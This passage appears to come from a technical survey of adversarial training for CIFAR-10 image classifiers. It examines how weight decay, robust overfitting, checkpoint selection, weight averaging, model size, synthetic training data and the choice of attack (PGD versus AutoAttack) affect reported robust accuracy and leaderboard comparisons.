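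A second possible reason is that networks with low weight decay learn faster but start to overfit sooner, so the longer schedule might suit them badly. Pang and colleagues tested this by cutting the learning rate at epochs 40 and 45, just before overfitting set in. The networks with low weight decay then matched the others on clean images but were still less robust.

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, give a mathematical account for a much simpler case. They fit a linear model to data with more dimensions than examples, where one true direction determines the output and there is no noise. The error of the fitted model has two parts. Let $a$ be the squared error along the true direction, and let $b$ be the squared length of the part of the model that points in irrelevant directions. An attacker who may move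 each input by up to ε, but only in irrelevant directions so that the correct output stays the same, raises the expected squared error to

$$R_\varepsilon = a + (1+\varepsilon^2)\,b + \sqrt{\frac{8\varepsilon^2}{\pi}\, b\,(a+b)}$$

Without an attacker (ε = 0), this reduces to $a + b$. Weight decay shrinks the whole model, which increases $a$ and decreases $b$. When the two count equally, the best weight decay in this noise-free model is zero. An attack exploits the model's response to irrelevant directions. This makes $b$ count for more, so some positive weight decay is best. For example, if ε = 0.4 and more weight decay changes $a$ from 0.50 to 0.56 and $b$ from 0.25 to 0.19, the ordinary error stays at 0.75, but the error under attack falls from 1.07 to 1.02.

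Stopping gradient descent early has an effect similar to weight decay in this model, so the same argument applies to early stopping. Donhauser and colleagues fit the regression without adversarial training but derive a similar result for adversarially trained linear classifiers. Neither result predicts how many points a deep network will gain.

The best weight decay also depends on the kind of training and the attacker. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) varies weight decay for networks that appear to be ordinarily trained, given their clean accuracy of up to 95%. One kind of attack transfers perturbations made on a different model, and the other only queries the network, so neither uses the network's own gradients. Accuracy under the transferred perturbations was 41% at a weight decay of 4 × 10⁻⁶ and zero at 5 × 10⁻⁴, the value that works well for PGD-AT. Accuracy under the query attacks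 barely differed (26% and 28%).

### TRADES with a different weight decay

To check that their findings weren't peculiar to PGD-AT, Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES. The original recipe had a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴, eval mode and ReLU, with ε = 0.031. They ran it with both weight decays, in both normalisation modes, for two budgets and two network sizes. The AutoAttack accuracies were:

| ε | Network | Mode | Weight decay 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Weight decay 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Gain |
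|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | WRN-34-10 | train | 51.52 | 53.51 | 1.99 |
| 0.031 | WRN-34-10 | eval (original) | 51.85 | 54.64 | 2.79 |
| 8/255 | WRN-34-10 | train | 50.94 | 53.83 | 2.89 |
| 8/255 | WRN-34-10 | eval | 51.54 | 53.80 | 2.26 |
| 8/255 | WRN-34-20 | train | 51.18 | 54.22 | 3.04 |
| 8/255 | WRN-34-20 | eval | 50.59 | 54.39 | 3.80 |

In the text, Pang and colleagues put the gain at about 4% under AutoAttack and about 1% on clean images. That describes the last row, where clean accuracy rises by 0.95 points. On the original recipe the gains are 2.79 and 0.17 points, and the average AutoAttack gain over all six pairs is 2.8. (The effect of network width on the best weight decay is a matter of model size.)

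Even the smaller gains changed the ranking. At ε = 8/255 and without extra training data, the best model on the AutoAttack leaderboard at the time, a WRN-34-20, scored 53.74%. The retrained TRADES reached 54.39% with the same architecture. On the narrower WRN-34-10 it averaged 53.94% over five runs, also higher than every entry on the list. With the old weight decay it would have ranked below all the leading entries.

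This new rank shows that the leaderboard had undervalued TRADES, but not that TRADES was the best method of 2020, because Pang and colleagues compared their retrained networks with other groups' released ones. The survey lists a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for two of the methods that TRADES overtook (at 53.51% and 52.84%), so they might have gained two or three points from the same change.

Two faster forms of adversarial training gained less when Pang and colleagues raised the weight decay from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴. FastAT, which takes one attack step per batch, went from 42.99% to 44.06%. FreeAT, which uses each gradient for both the attack and the weight update, went from 44.24% to 45.66%. Both train for far fewer epochs than the default recipe, which may leave them less time to overfit.

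### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, accuracy on test images usually keeps improving, or at least doesn't get worse, for as long as training runs. Adversarial training behaves differently. Rice and colleagues repeated the original PGD-AT experiment on CIFAR-10 and saw robust accuracy on test images jump soon after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. From then on it declined, while robust accuracy on the training images continued to rise. They named this robust overfitting. They report error rates, which convert to the following accuracies under PGD:

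| Dataset | ε | Best checkpoint (%) | End of training (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |

TRADES also overfits. When Rice and colleagues ran its public code for a full training schedule, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at the best checkpoint to 49.4% at the end. With early stopping, their PGD-AT model reached 57.7% against the same 20-step PGD attack used in the TRADES paper, which had reported 56.6% for TRADES. From this they concluded that early stopping alone could match the gains of almost all recent improvements on PGD-AT.

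That conclusion was slightly too strong. Gowal and colleagues trained both methods with the same WRN-28-10 and the same stopping rule, and tested them with a stronger set of attacks. PGD-AT averaged 50.80% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.23, and TRADES scored 51.91%. With 500,000 extra training images, TRADES led by 1.04 points. TRADES therefore seems to have a real advantage of about one point, which is a small part of its nine-point lead over the original PGD-AT model on RobustBench.

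Rice and colleagues also tested stronger weight decay, cutout (which blanks out a patch of each training image) and mixup (which blends pairs of images and their labels) on a ResNet-18. At the end of training, none of these did as well as early stopping, and combining them with early stopping added at most 0.4 points. These results are compatible with the large effect of weight decay that Pang and colleagues found, because the two groups searched different ranges. Rice and colleagues tried values from 5 × 10⁻⁴ upwards, increasing tenfold each time, so their search did not include the low values that cost PGD-AT several points.

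Later work links weight decay and overfitting more closely. In *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2023), Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani trained WRN-28-10 networks over a fine grid of weight-decay values. The networks overfitted at low values. High values prevented this but worsened the fit to the training data and reduced robustness. Even the best fixed value, 8.9 × 10⁻⁴, left some overfitting. Their method adjusts the weight decay at every step to keep the size of its gradient in a constant ratio to that of the training loss. It scored 50.03% under AutoAttack, 4.84 points above the best fixed value.

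Tuning one setting thoroughly doesn't produce a strong baseline if the rest of the training recipe is weak. The researchers tuned their PGD-AT baseline over up to twice as many values as their own method, which makes the comparison look fair, but the baseline scores 45.19%. Gowal and colleagues trained a PGD-AT baseline on the same architecture three years earlier, and it averages 50.80%, which is also higher than the new method's score. The two recipes differ in the learning-rate schedule, the number of attack steps in training and the share of training images held back.

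It is less clear why adversarial training overfits. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes the overfitting to networks memorising hard labels, which give all the probability to one class. This would fit the modest benefit of label smoothing. The linear analysis of Donhauser and colleagues suggests that overfitting doesn't require mislabelled or ambiguous images, because it appears even in data without noise.

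The amount of training data affects which checkpoint is best. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), two 400-epoch runs without generated images reached their best checkpoints at epochs 86 and 88. With 20 million generated images, the best checkpoint came at the end of training, and early stopping hardly helped.

A comparison table can mislead when one method overfits and another doesn't. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) reports a large drop between the best and last checkpoints for PGD-AT on two architectures and no drop for its own method. Comparing only last checkpoints favors such a method by all the accuracy that PGD-AT loses after its peak, which was 8.2 points in Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run. Simply stopping PGD-AT early recovers those points. Comparing best checkpoints removes this advantage, but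 the results then depend on how the best checkpoint was chosen.

### Validation images and test images

The proper way to choose a checkpoint without using the test images is to hold back some training images, attack them at intervals during training and keep the checkpoint that does best on them. Gowal and colleagues used 1,024 validation images and a 40-step attack. Ghiasi and colleagues held back a tenth of the training set but used only three attack steps, which takes less compute but ranks checkpoints less reliably.

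A shortcut is to choose a checkpoint by attacking the test images during training and reporting the best result. Each checkpoint's score on a finite test set depends partly on luck, so picking the highest score tends to select for luck as well as for better weights. Kanai and colleagues state that they stopped early based on robust accuracy on the test set under PGD-10, then measured AutoAttack accuracy on the same images. The "best" figures of Rice and colleagues in the table above also come from the test set.

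Rice and colleagues measured the effect of choosing a checkpoint by its test accuracy. They trained a ResNet-18 with 1,000 images held back. The checkpoint that did best on those images scored 53.1% on the test set, and the best checkpoint by test accuracy scored 53.3%, a difference of 0.2 points, or 20 images. Part of this difference comes from the small number of held-back images rather than from bias, since a choice based on only 1,000 images will sometimes miss the truly best checkpoint.

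One training run is weak evidence, but a result in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) allows a rough check. The paper compared three checkpoints with nearly the same robust accuracy, all from a single run. Of the 10,000 test images, each checkpoint got an average of 888 wrong that the other two got right, so two such checkpoints disagree on at least 1,776 images. If each disagreement is equally likely to favour either checkpoint, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about √1,776 ≈ 42 images, or 0.42 points, from chance alone. If scores are normally distributed, as is usually assumed, choosing the best of five equally good checkpoints on the test set would inflate the result by about 0.35 points, and choosing the best of ten by about 0.46.

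These estimates assume checkpoints far enough apart to make different errors. Neighbouring checkpoints share more of their errors, and a network that overfits quickly has only a few checkpoints near its peak, so the bias for PGD-AT may well be closer to the 0.2 points that Rice and colleagues found. A method that stays at its peak for longer has more checkpoints to choose from, so one of them is more likely to score well by chance. Selecting the checkpoint for every row on the test set therefore makes the bias similar across rows but not identical.

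In Kanai and colleagues' own table, where all methods follow the same rule, most of the bias should cancel. The bias matters when someone compares their figures with results that other authors selected on validation images. A few tenths of a point would be enough to reverse the order of Kanai and colleagues' loss and the AWP model on RobustBench, which are only 0.14 points apart. Still, choosing a checkpoint on the wrong images distorts the comparison far less than reporting the last checkpoint for a method that overfits.

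### Weight averaging and augmentation

Averaging the weights makes the choice of checkpoint less delicate. Alongside the weights θ that training updates, the program keeps a second set θ′ and moves it slightly towards θ after each step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With τ = 0.999, for example, θ′ moves a thousandth of the way each time. Only θ′ goes into the final network, so averaging adds almost nothing to the training compute. Gowal and colleagues found that it raised the robust accuracy of PGD-AT on WRN-28-10 by 1.41 points, more than the 1.11 points they gained by switching from PGD-AT to TRADES. With extra training data, averaging still added 0.73 points. The averaged network also stayed near its best robust accuracy for about 25 epochs, so stopping slightly too early or too late did less harm.

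A new method that includes weight averaging starts about a point ahead of a baseline without it. Pan and Yao address this in their 2026 benchmark by treating PGD-AT with and without averaging as separate baselines.

Averaging also changed the findings on augmentation, which alters training images at random. Rice et al. and Gowal et al. had both concluded in 2020 that nothing beyond the standard shifts and flips improved robust accuracy. Rebuffi et al. tested CutMix, which replaces a patch of one image with a patch from another, for TRADES on WRN-28-10. Without averaging, CutMix and standard cropping had about the same best robust accuracy, consistent with the earlier results. With averaging, cropping reached 54.44% and CutMix 57.50%.

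Their explanation starts from the 888 separate errors. Averaging the predictions of several networks that make different mistakes usually beats each of them, and averaging the weights of nearby checkpoints approximates this. It works best when the later checkpoints are as good as the earlier ones. With cropping, the network overfits and the later checkpoints make the average worse. CutMix prevents the overfitting, which leaves many good checkpoints to average. Consistent with this, a slower-moving average always helped with CutMix, but with cropping it helped only up to τ = 0.9925.

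Averaging alone improved cropping by 0.78 points here, and CutMix alone gave no improvement. Together they improved on cropping without averaging by nearly four points. A study that changed one setting at a time would have found little benefit from either. The 2020 augmentation experiments were correct for their recipes, but they didn't show that augmentation was useless for adversarial training.

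*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) supports the same conclusion for a very different kind of data, images that record many wavelengths of light.

In its experiments, no single augmentation improved both clean and robust accuracy, but drawing from a wider pool of augmentations steadily raised robust accuracy.

For TRADES on a WRN-34-10, these recipe changes shift robust accuracy by up to about five points. The released 2019 model scores 53.08% under AutoAttack, and Pang and colleagues' retrained version averages 53.94% at the slightly larger ε of 8/255. Rebuffi and colleagues trained for 400 epochs with weight averaging and the SiLU activation, and reached 55.13% with standard cropping and 58.09% with CutMix. Their attack differs a little from AutoAttack, but the two gave results within 0.1 points on Gowal and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 models. A paper can therefore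 print any of these four figures in a row labelled "TRADES, WRN-34-10".

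## Model size and extra training data

All four TRADES figures come from a WRN-34-10. Many tables also compare networks that differ in size and in the number of training images. Either difference can change robust accuracy more than changing the entire training recipe does.

### One method on several networks

Comparing networks of different sizes trained with the same method shows the effect of size. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) does this with TRADES, training three networks with one recipe and the same 100 million computer-generated images. RobustBench also lists methods submitted in two sizes and trained without additional images, including *LAS-AT* and *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*.

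| Method | Additional images | Smaller network | Larger network | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million | PreActResNet-18: 58.50% | WRN-28-10: 63.38% | 4.88 |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million | WRN-28-10: 63.38% | WRN-70-16: 66.10% | 2.72 |
| Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds | None | ResNet-18: 51.06% | WRN-34-10: 58.04% | 6.98 |
| LAS-AT | None | WRN-34-10: 56.26% | WRN-70-16: 57.61% | 1.35 |

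Across the three networks trained with generated images, robust accuracy rises by 7.60 points and clean accuracy by 1.39. The last two rows isolate the effect of model size only if each group used the same training recipe for both networks.

Gains between methods are usually much smaller than gains from larger models or extra data. On a WRN-28-10 with 20 million generated images, a newer loss function reaches 67.73% on RobustBench, 0.42 points above the older model from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (67.31%). The seven best WRN-34-10 entries without additional images, published between 2020 and 2024, score between 56.17% and 58.04%, a range of 1.87 points. Moving one method from a ResNet-18 to a WRN-34-10 changes its score by more than three times that range.

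On CIFAR-100, the gap between model sizes is again larger than the gap between loss functions, in the same proportion. On RobustBench's leaderboard, the larger of two networks trained with 50 million generated images scores 3.84 points higher than the smaller one under AutoAttack. Training with the newer loss function gives a score 0.35 points higher than training with the older one.

Each further increase in model size adds less robustness. In 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues submitted four networks trained with one million generated images. A PreActResNet-18 scored 56.66%, a WRN-28-10 60.73%, a WRN-70-16 64.20% and a WRN-106-16 64.58%, so the last 36 layers added 0.38 points. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also reports that robustness does not rise in proportion to model size.

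### When a wider network scores lower

Larger networks can do worse if the training settings don't suit them. Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES at ε = 8/255, with ReLU and eval-mode batch normalisation, on a WRN-34-10 and a WRN-34-20, which has about four times as many parameters. Doubling the width lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.54% to 50.59% with a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴, but raised it from 53.80% to 54.39% with 5 × 10⁻⁴. If a paper tested width with only one of these settings, its choice of weight decay would determine whether the wider network appeared better or worse.

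The evidence for the reversal is not very strong. In train mode the wider network scored slightly higher with both weight decays, and for PGD-AT it scored higher with all three that Pang and colleagues tried. But under PGD-10 the wider network was less accurate in all three comparisons at a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴, by 0.69 to 1.37 points. Chance could also contribute to the reversal. Gowal and colleagues trained ten WRN-28-10 networks with one recipe and got a standard deviation of 0.39 points. If single runs here vary as much, the difference between the two width effects has a standard deviation of about 0.78 points from chance alone. The observed difference of 1.54 points is about twice that.

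In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) distinguish clean accuracy from perturbation stability, the share of images whose predicted label, right or wrong, stays the same everywhere within ε. Robust accuracy depends on both, and TRADES is based on a similar two-part split of the error. Wu and colleagues used TRADES to train 34-layer wide residual networks of several widths, and found that clean accuracy rose with width while stability fell steadily. The network with a width of 5 was slightly more robust than the one with a width of 10, because the wider network lost more in stability than it gained in accuracy.

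Their explanation concerns how fast the loss can change as the input moves. If a small change of size $r$ in the image can raise the loss by at most $Lr$, then an attack with budget ε can raise it by at most $\varepsilon L$. Using a theory of very wide networks, the neural tangent kernel, they argue that $L$ grows with width. A wider network therefore starts with more instability for the TRADES penalty to suppress, and the same coefficient suppresses too little of it. (The argument works through an upper bound, so the measured decline in stability is better evidence than the theory.)

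The remedy is to raise the coefficient along with the width. Wu and colleagues warn that the common practice of tuning it on a small network and reusing the value on a large one puts the large network at a disadvantage. They propose a rule that adjusts the coefficient automatically. Their coefficient is the 1/λ of the original TRADES paper. Pang and colleagues' results suggest that wider networks may also need more weight decay.

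Giving every method in a comparison table the same large network doesn't guarantee a fair test. If researchers tune their own method on a WRN-34-20 but leave TRADES at the coefficient that suited a narrower network, part of the gap between the two methods comes from tuning.

### Depth, width and the last stage

A wide residual network has three stages, each of which can have its own depth and width, although a name like "WRN-34-10" gives only one of each. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Huang, Lu and colleagues adversarially trained all 343 combinations of seven depths across the three stages, then all 512 combinations of eight widths. They conclude that adding layers or channels does not automatically help, although the rank correlation between depth and robust accuracy was not negligible, at 0.56, compared with 0.22 for width.

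How depth and width were distributed across the stages mattered more than their totals. In the best networks, the last stage had about half as many blocks as each of the first two and was also narrower. The worst networks had most of their depth or width in the last stage. Standard wide residual networks have the same number of blocks and the same width multiplier in all three stages.

Huang and colleagues then fixed the number of arithmetic operations per image and traded depth against width. Robust accuracy peaked when the ratio of total depth (in blocks) to total width (in multipliers) was about 7 to 3, and fell quickly beyond that. Deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones with the same number of operations, although the standard WRN-34-10 is relatively wide.

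A better design can improve robustness more than a bigger network. In the RobustResNet paper's TRADES runs, averaged over three seeds, going from a WRN-28-10 to a WRN-70-16 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 51.66% to 52.80%. The paper's smallest design, RobustResNet-A1, which combines new proportions with a new type of block, reached 54.42% with 19.2 million parameters, compared with 267 million for the WRN-70-16.

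### How generated images enter training

Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Until 2021, researchers usually added photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a much larger collection that its creators have since withdrawn because it contained offensive pictures. Gowal and colleagues generated new images instead.

1. Generator. Train an image generator on the 50,000 training images. Their best results came from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps.
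2. Labels. Train an ordinary classifier, with no robustness, on the same images and let it label the generator's output. Theirs labelled 95.68% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly.
3. Sampling. Draw 100,000 images per class, or one million in total, and store them.
4. Training. Fill every batch with a fixed mix of real and generated images, attack both kinds and update the weights as usual.

Adding one million generated images to the training data raised a WRN-28-10 from an average of 54.44% to 60.73%. With 100 million images it reached 63.38%, but that run was also five times as long, so the extra 2.65 points reflect both more data and more training. A small model with extra data can outperform a much larger one without it. A PreActResNet-18 trained with 100 million generated images scored 58.50%, while a WRN-70-16 trained without any scored 57.14%.

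Generated images can help even when they look unrealistic. Gowal and colleagues also fitted a simple Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and sampled very blurry pictures from it. Training on batches of 80% real images and 20% blurry ones improved robust accuracy by 0.93 points, about as much as switching from PGD-AT to TRADES. They argue that generated images help when the labels are right and the images cover the range of real pictures. A large enough network can then ignore unrealistic images, while a small one wastes capacity on them. In an artificial test where 99% of the added images were blurry, a WRN-70-16 beat a ResNet-18 by 17.37 points. The gap was smaller with realistic images.

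The quality of the extra images matters a great deal. Depending on which of five generators supplied one million images, the same WRN-28-10 scored from 55.37% (blurry Gaussian samples) to 60.73% (the diffusion model). Images from a single generator also differ in value. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) describes sorting six million diffusion images into ten groups by how easily a trained detector could tell them from real ones. A ResNet-18 trained with the most realistic group was up to four points more robust than one trained with the least realistic.

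By 2023, image generators had improved enough that the number of synthetic images was a poor guide to a model's robust accuracy. RobustBench lists one WRN-70-16 at 66.10%, trained with 100 million images from the 2021 diffusion model, and another at 70.69%, trained with 50 million from a newer one. The table note "trained with synthetic data" would fit both models, although their accuracy differs by more than four points.

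### The scaling study behind the 73.71% entry

Size, data and image quality all vary at once on the leaderboard. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, separated them by training eight wide residual networks, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million images each. They drew the images from generators of seven different qualities, nearly always used each image only once, and fitted a formula to the resulting losses:

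$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images processed. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, and the second shrinks as $D$ grows. $E$ is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. $B$ and $E$ depend on image quality, which Bartoldson and colleagues measure with the Fréchet inception distance. This distance compares features of generated and real images and is lower for better generators.

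Training a network of size $N$ on $D$ images takes close to $7822\,ND$ operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger network can train on fewer images. The loss formula gives the split with the lowest loss. With good images, the best network size grew as compute to the power 0.48, and the best number of images as compute to the power 0.52. With a hundred times as much compute, the network should therefore be about nine times larger and train on about eleven times as many images. With the worst images, a different fitting method gave exponents of 0.73 for size and 0.27 for images, so most of the extra compute should go into size, because more bad images add little.

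By this measure, the leading model of 2023, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same training compute on a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters, which could process about 3.4 times as many images. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger model. The smaller network is also deeper and narrower, so some of the gain may come from its shape, which would be consistent with Huang and colleagues' findings.

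They then used more compute to train a WRN-94-16. It processed 500 million images, with seven synthetic images for every real one, and 300 million of the synthetic images were different. The model tops RobustBench at 73.71%. The sizes of shallower models in the same family suggest that it has about 365 million parameters. If so, the formula puts its training compute at nearly seven times that of the 2023 model. It leads that model by three points, although both used TRADES with almost the same settings.

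Further scaling looks unpromising. The fitted curves level off near 90% robust accuracy, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations. The exact ceiling is very uncertain because it is extrapolated over roughly nine orders of magnitude, but Bartoldson and colleagues found a plausible reason for a ceiling to exist. Three members of their team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best model got wrong. They judged 727 invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. Without those images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

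### What the "extra data" column counts

The 73.71% model has a cross beside it because RobustBench's column records whether a model learned from images outside CIFAR-10's training set. Images from a generator trained only on that set don't count, whether there are one million or 300 million, because the generator adds no outside photographs.

The distinction suits its purpose, because anyone with the 50,000 training images and enough compute could have produced the generated images, but not the Tiny Images photographs. But the column will mislead a reader who uses it to find models trained on equal data. The best entry with a cross and no note about synthetic images ranks 38th, at 58.09%, which is 15.62 points below another model with a cross.

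The extra-data column is also inconsistent. MeanSparse, in second place, adds an operation to the 73.71% model, and its entry is marked as using extra data even though the original model's isn't. Some controlled benchmarks ban external data altogether. This rules out the extra photographs, but the benchmarks' designers still have to decide whether to allow generated images.

### Do synthetic images inflate the scores?

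Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, argue that large synthetic datasets give models an unfair advantage. A generator that produces tens of millions of pictures will by chance produce some that closely resemble particular test images. A model trained on them has, in effect, practised on near-duplicates of the test. They report three findings:

- Synthetic datasets are significantly more similar to the test set than the original training data are.
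- The test images on which robustness benefits most are those with the closest synthetic matches.
- Training on a small fraction of the synthetic images, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, can give about the same robustness as training on all of them.

One reply is that the generator was trained only on the 50,000 training images, which the leaderboard allows every competitor to use. Close matches between synthetic images and test images would then suggest that the generator has learned what CIFAR-10 pictures look like. The synthetic images should come just as close to a new test set collected in the same way, and the extra robustness should carry over to it.

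This reply deals well with the first finding, because fifty million samples from roughly the right distribution will contain closer matches to almost any picture than 50,000 will, even if they are new photographs. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues also took 10,000 diffusion images and checked whether the nearest neighbour of each was a training image, a test image or another generated image. It was a training image for 29.29% of them and a test image for 29.17%. If the generator had copied its training data, far more of the nearest neighbours would have been training images, as they were for blended training images in the same comparison (90.34% training, 3.91% test). A leak from the test set should have pushed the test figure above the training figure. The check used far fewer images than a full synthetic dataset, so it is weak evidence about rare near-duplicates.

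The second finding is harder to interpret. Test images with close synthetic matches are likely to be typical of their class, such as a ship seen from the side on blue water, and extra data of any kind may help most with typical images. Separating the effect of close matches from the effect of typicality would require comparing test images that are equally typical but differ in how close their nearest synthetic match is.

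The third finding, the most striking, depends on using the test set to select images. Choosing the 1% of synthetic images nearest to the test images gives the model information about where the test images are, which the generator could not have provided. The result suggests that most synthetic images contribute little to the score on this test set, but it doesn't show that models trained on unselected images get their scores from the same 1%. Realism could also play a part, since the most realistic images gave the best results when researchers sorted them with a detector.

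On CIFAR-10, the reply seems mostly right, and "inflated" seems too strong for the scores themselves. A direct test would be to freeze the synthetic dataset, collect new test images and check whether models trained on the synthetic data keep their lead. The case is different when the generator was trained on data outside the classifier's training set. For Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, Gowal and colleagues used a generator trained on ImageNet. Robust accuracy rose by 5.10 points and clean accuracy by 9.39. On ImageNet, where the generator and classifier were trained on the same dataset, the gains were 0.86 and 0.04 points.

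Pan and colleagues make a stronger case when they ask for revised protocols and more transparency. Even without any leak, training on 50 million generated images gives a method an advantage over one that uses none, which inflates the measured difference between them by several points.

### Which quantity to match

A fair comparison between networks must hold some property equal, and the usual choices lead to different results. The following figures come from Huang and colleagues' TRADES runs. WRN-34-R is an earlier design with a reduced last stage.

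| Network | Parameters (millions) | Operations per image (billions) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 | 9.60 | 51.97 |
| WRN-34-R | 68.1 | 19.1 | 53.23 |
| WRN-46-14 | 128 | 18.6 | 52.63 |

WRN-34-R leads WRN-34-12, which it matches in parameters, by 1.26 points, but it needs twice as many operations per image. Its lead over WRN-46-14, which it matches in operations, is 0.60 points. Parameter and operation counts differ because a convolution applies the same weights at many positions, and early stages cover more positions than late ones.

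Parameter count is the right thing to match when memory is limited, for example on a small device. For most claims about architecture, it is better to match operations per image, because they determine the computation needed for each prediction and most of the computation in each attack step during training. They don't determine speed exactly. Pang and colleagues note that DenseNet, the most robust of several architectures with similar parameter counts, may take longer to run.

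Matching models on training compute is right when the claim is about how to get the most robustness from a budget, as in the scaling study. Training compute also matters whenever one model has trained for much longer than another. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% for a vision transformer, an architecture that splits an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. The paper presents this as a 3.90-point improvement over the 71.07% scored by the best wide residual network on the leaderboard at the time.

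That network was trained for 2,000 epochs and the transformer for 10,000. After 2,000 epochs, the same transformer scored 72.17%, so 2.80 points of its 3.90-point lead came from longer training. Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16 is a closer match, since its 500 million images also amount to 10,000 epochs. The transformer leads it by 1.26 points and used fewer distinct synthetic images. A smaller transformer in the same paper is better evidence for the architecture. It has a third of the parameters of a standard WRN-70-16 and uses 56% of the operations, yet it scored 71.31% after 2,000 epochs, against 70.69% for the WRN-70-16.

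The smaller transformer's result also depends on the training data. When Wu and colleagues trained it on real images alone for 1,000 epochs, it scored 56.85% under a 40-step PGD attack. With nine generated images for every real one, it scored 73.77%. Without generated images, it would probably have scored lower than the wide residual network, which reached 57.14% under a stronger attack.

A comparison of training methods should use the same network and training images for each method. If one method needs more computation per step, training the baseline for extra epochs is fair compensation when there are plenty of generated images. With only the 50,000 real images, PGD-AT overfits and can't benefit from extra epochs, so the baseline should get the same computation budget in a form that helps it, such as more tuning runs or a larger network reported in a separate row.

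## Attack strength and threat-model settings

The ranking of two methods can change with the attack, even when they share a network, a training set and a recipe. Pang and colleagues trained a WRN-34-20 with PGD-AT and with TRADES, using matching settings. PGD-AT was more accurate under PGD-10 (57.57% against 57.40%), but TRADES was more accurate under AutoAttack (54.22% against 53.26%). These are single runs, and a lead of 0.17 points means very little. But a reader who saw only the PGD-10 figures would conclude that TRADES adds nothing on this network, although it leads by almost a point under AutoAttack.

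### PGD-20 and AutoAttack in one column

Every attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a column that mixes attacks compares loose bounds with tight ones. If a paper reports 54.0% for a new method under AutoAttack but copies the PGD-20 figure of 56.61% for TRADES, the new method seems to trail by 2.6 points. The same TRADES weights score 53.08% under AutoAttack, so the new method leads by 0.9 points when both are tested with that attack. The mistake can just as easily favour the new method, if its figure comes from PGD-20 and the copied baseline figure comes from AutoAttack.

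Subtracting a fixed amount from every PGD figure doesn't make it comparable with AutoAttack figures, because the gap between the two varies. In results from Pang and colleagues, who used one version of PGD-10 throughout, the gap was 3.02 points for PGD-AT on a WRN-34-10 with the lowest weight decay, 4.41 with the default weight decay, and 7.18 for a ResNet-18 whose training attacks stopped early. The gap varies much more between papers.

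### Forty-nine published models under one attack

Croce and Hein measured that spread in their 2020 study introducing AutoAttack. They collected more than 50 models from 35 published defences, using the original weights where available and otherwise retraining with the released code. They ran AutoAttack on every model without tuning it to any of them, nearly always on the full test set, and compared the results with the accuracies in the original papers.

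For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the other model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the original evaluation had used 180 restarts of a 200-step attack, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at ε = 8/255, the median drop was about four points.

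The next table shows three defences whose accuracy fell sharply: adversarial interpolation training, feature scattering, and a method that restricts a network's hidden features. The fourth row shows a model trained with additional unlabelled photographs for comparison. The middle columns give the accuracy under individual components of AutoAttack.

| Defence | Claimed (%) | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy (%) | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR (%) | Square Attack (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
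|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6 | 64.42 | 37.29 | 59.12 | 36.64 |
| Restricted hidden space | 32.32 | 8.16 | 1.13 | 33.91 | 0.28 |
| Additional unlabelled data | 62.5 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 66.63 | 59.53 |

Adversarial interpolation has the highest claimed accuracy of all 25 models, 68.7%, but under AutoAttack it is 7.59 points less robust than the original PGD-AT model. A later paper that copied the 68.7% would have compared its own method against an unrealistically high baseline. Omitting the method because the figure looked suspicious would have been correct, but the paper couldn't have documented why.

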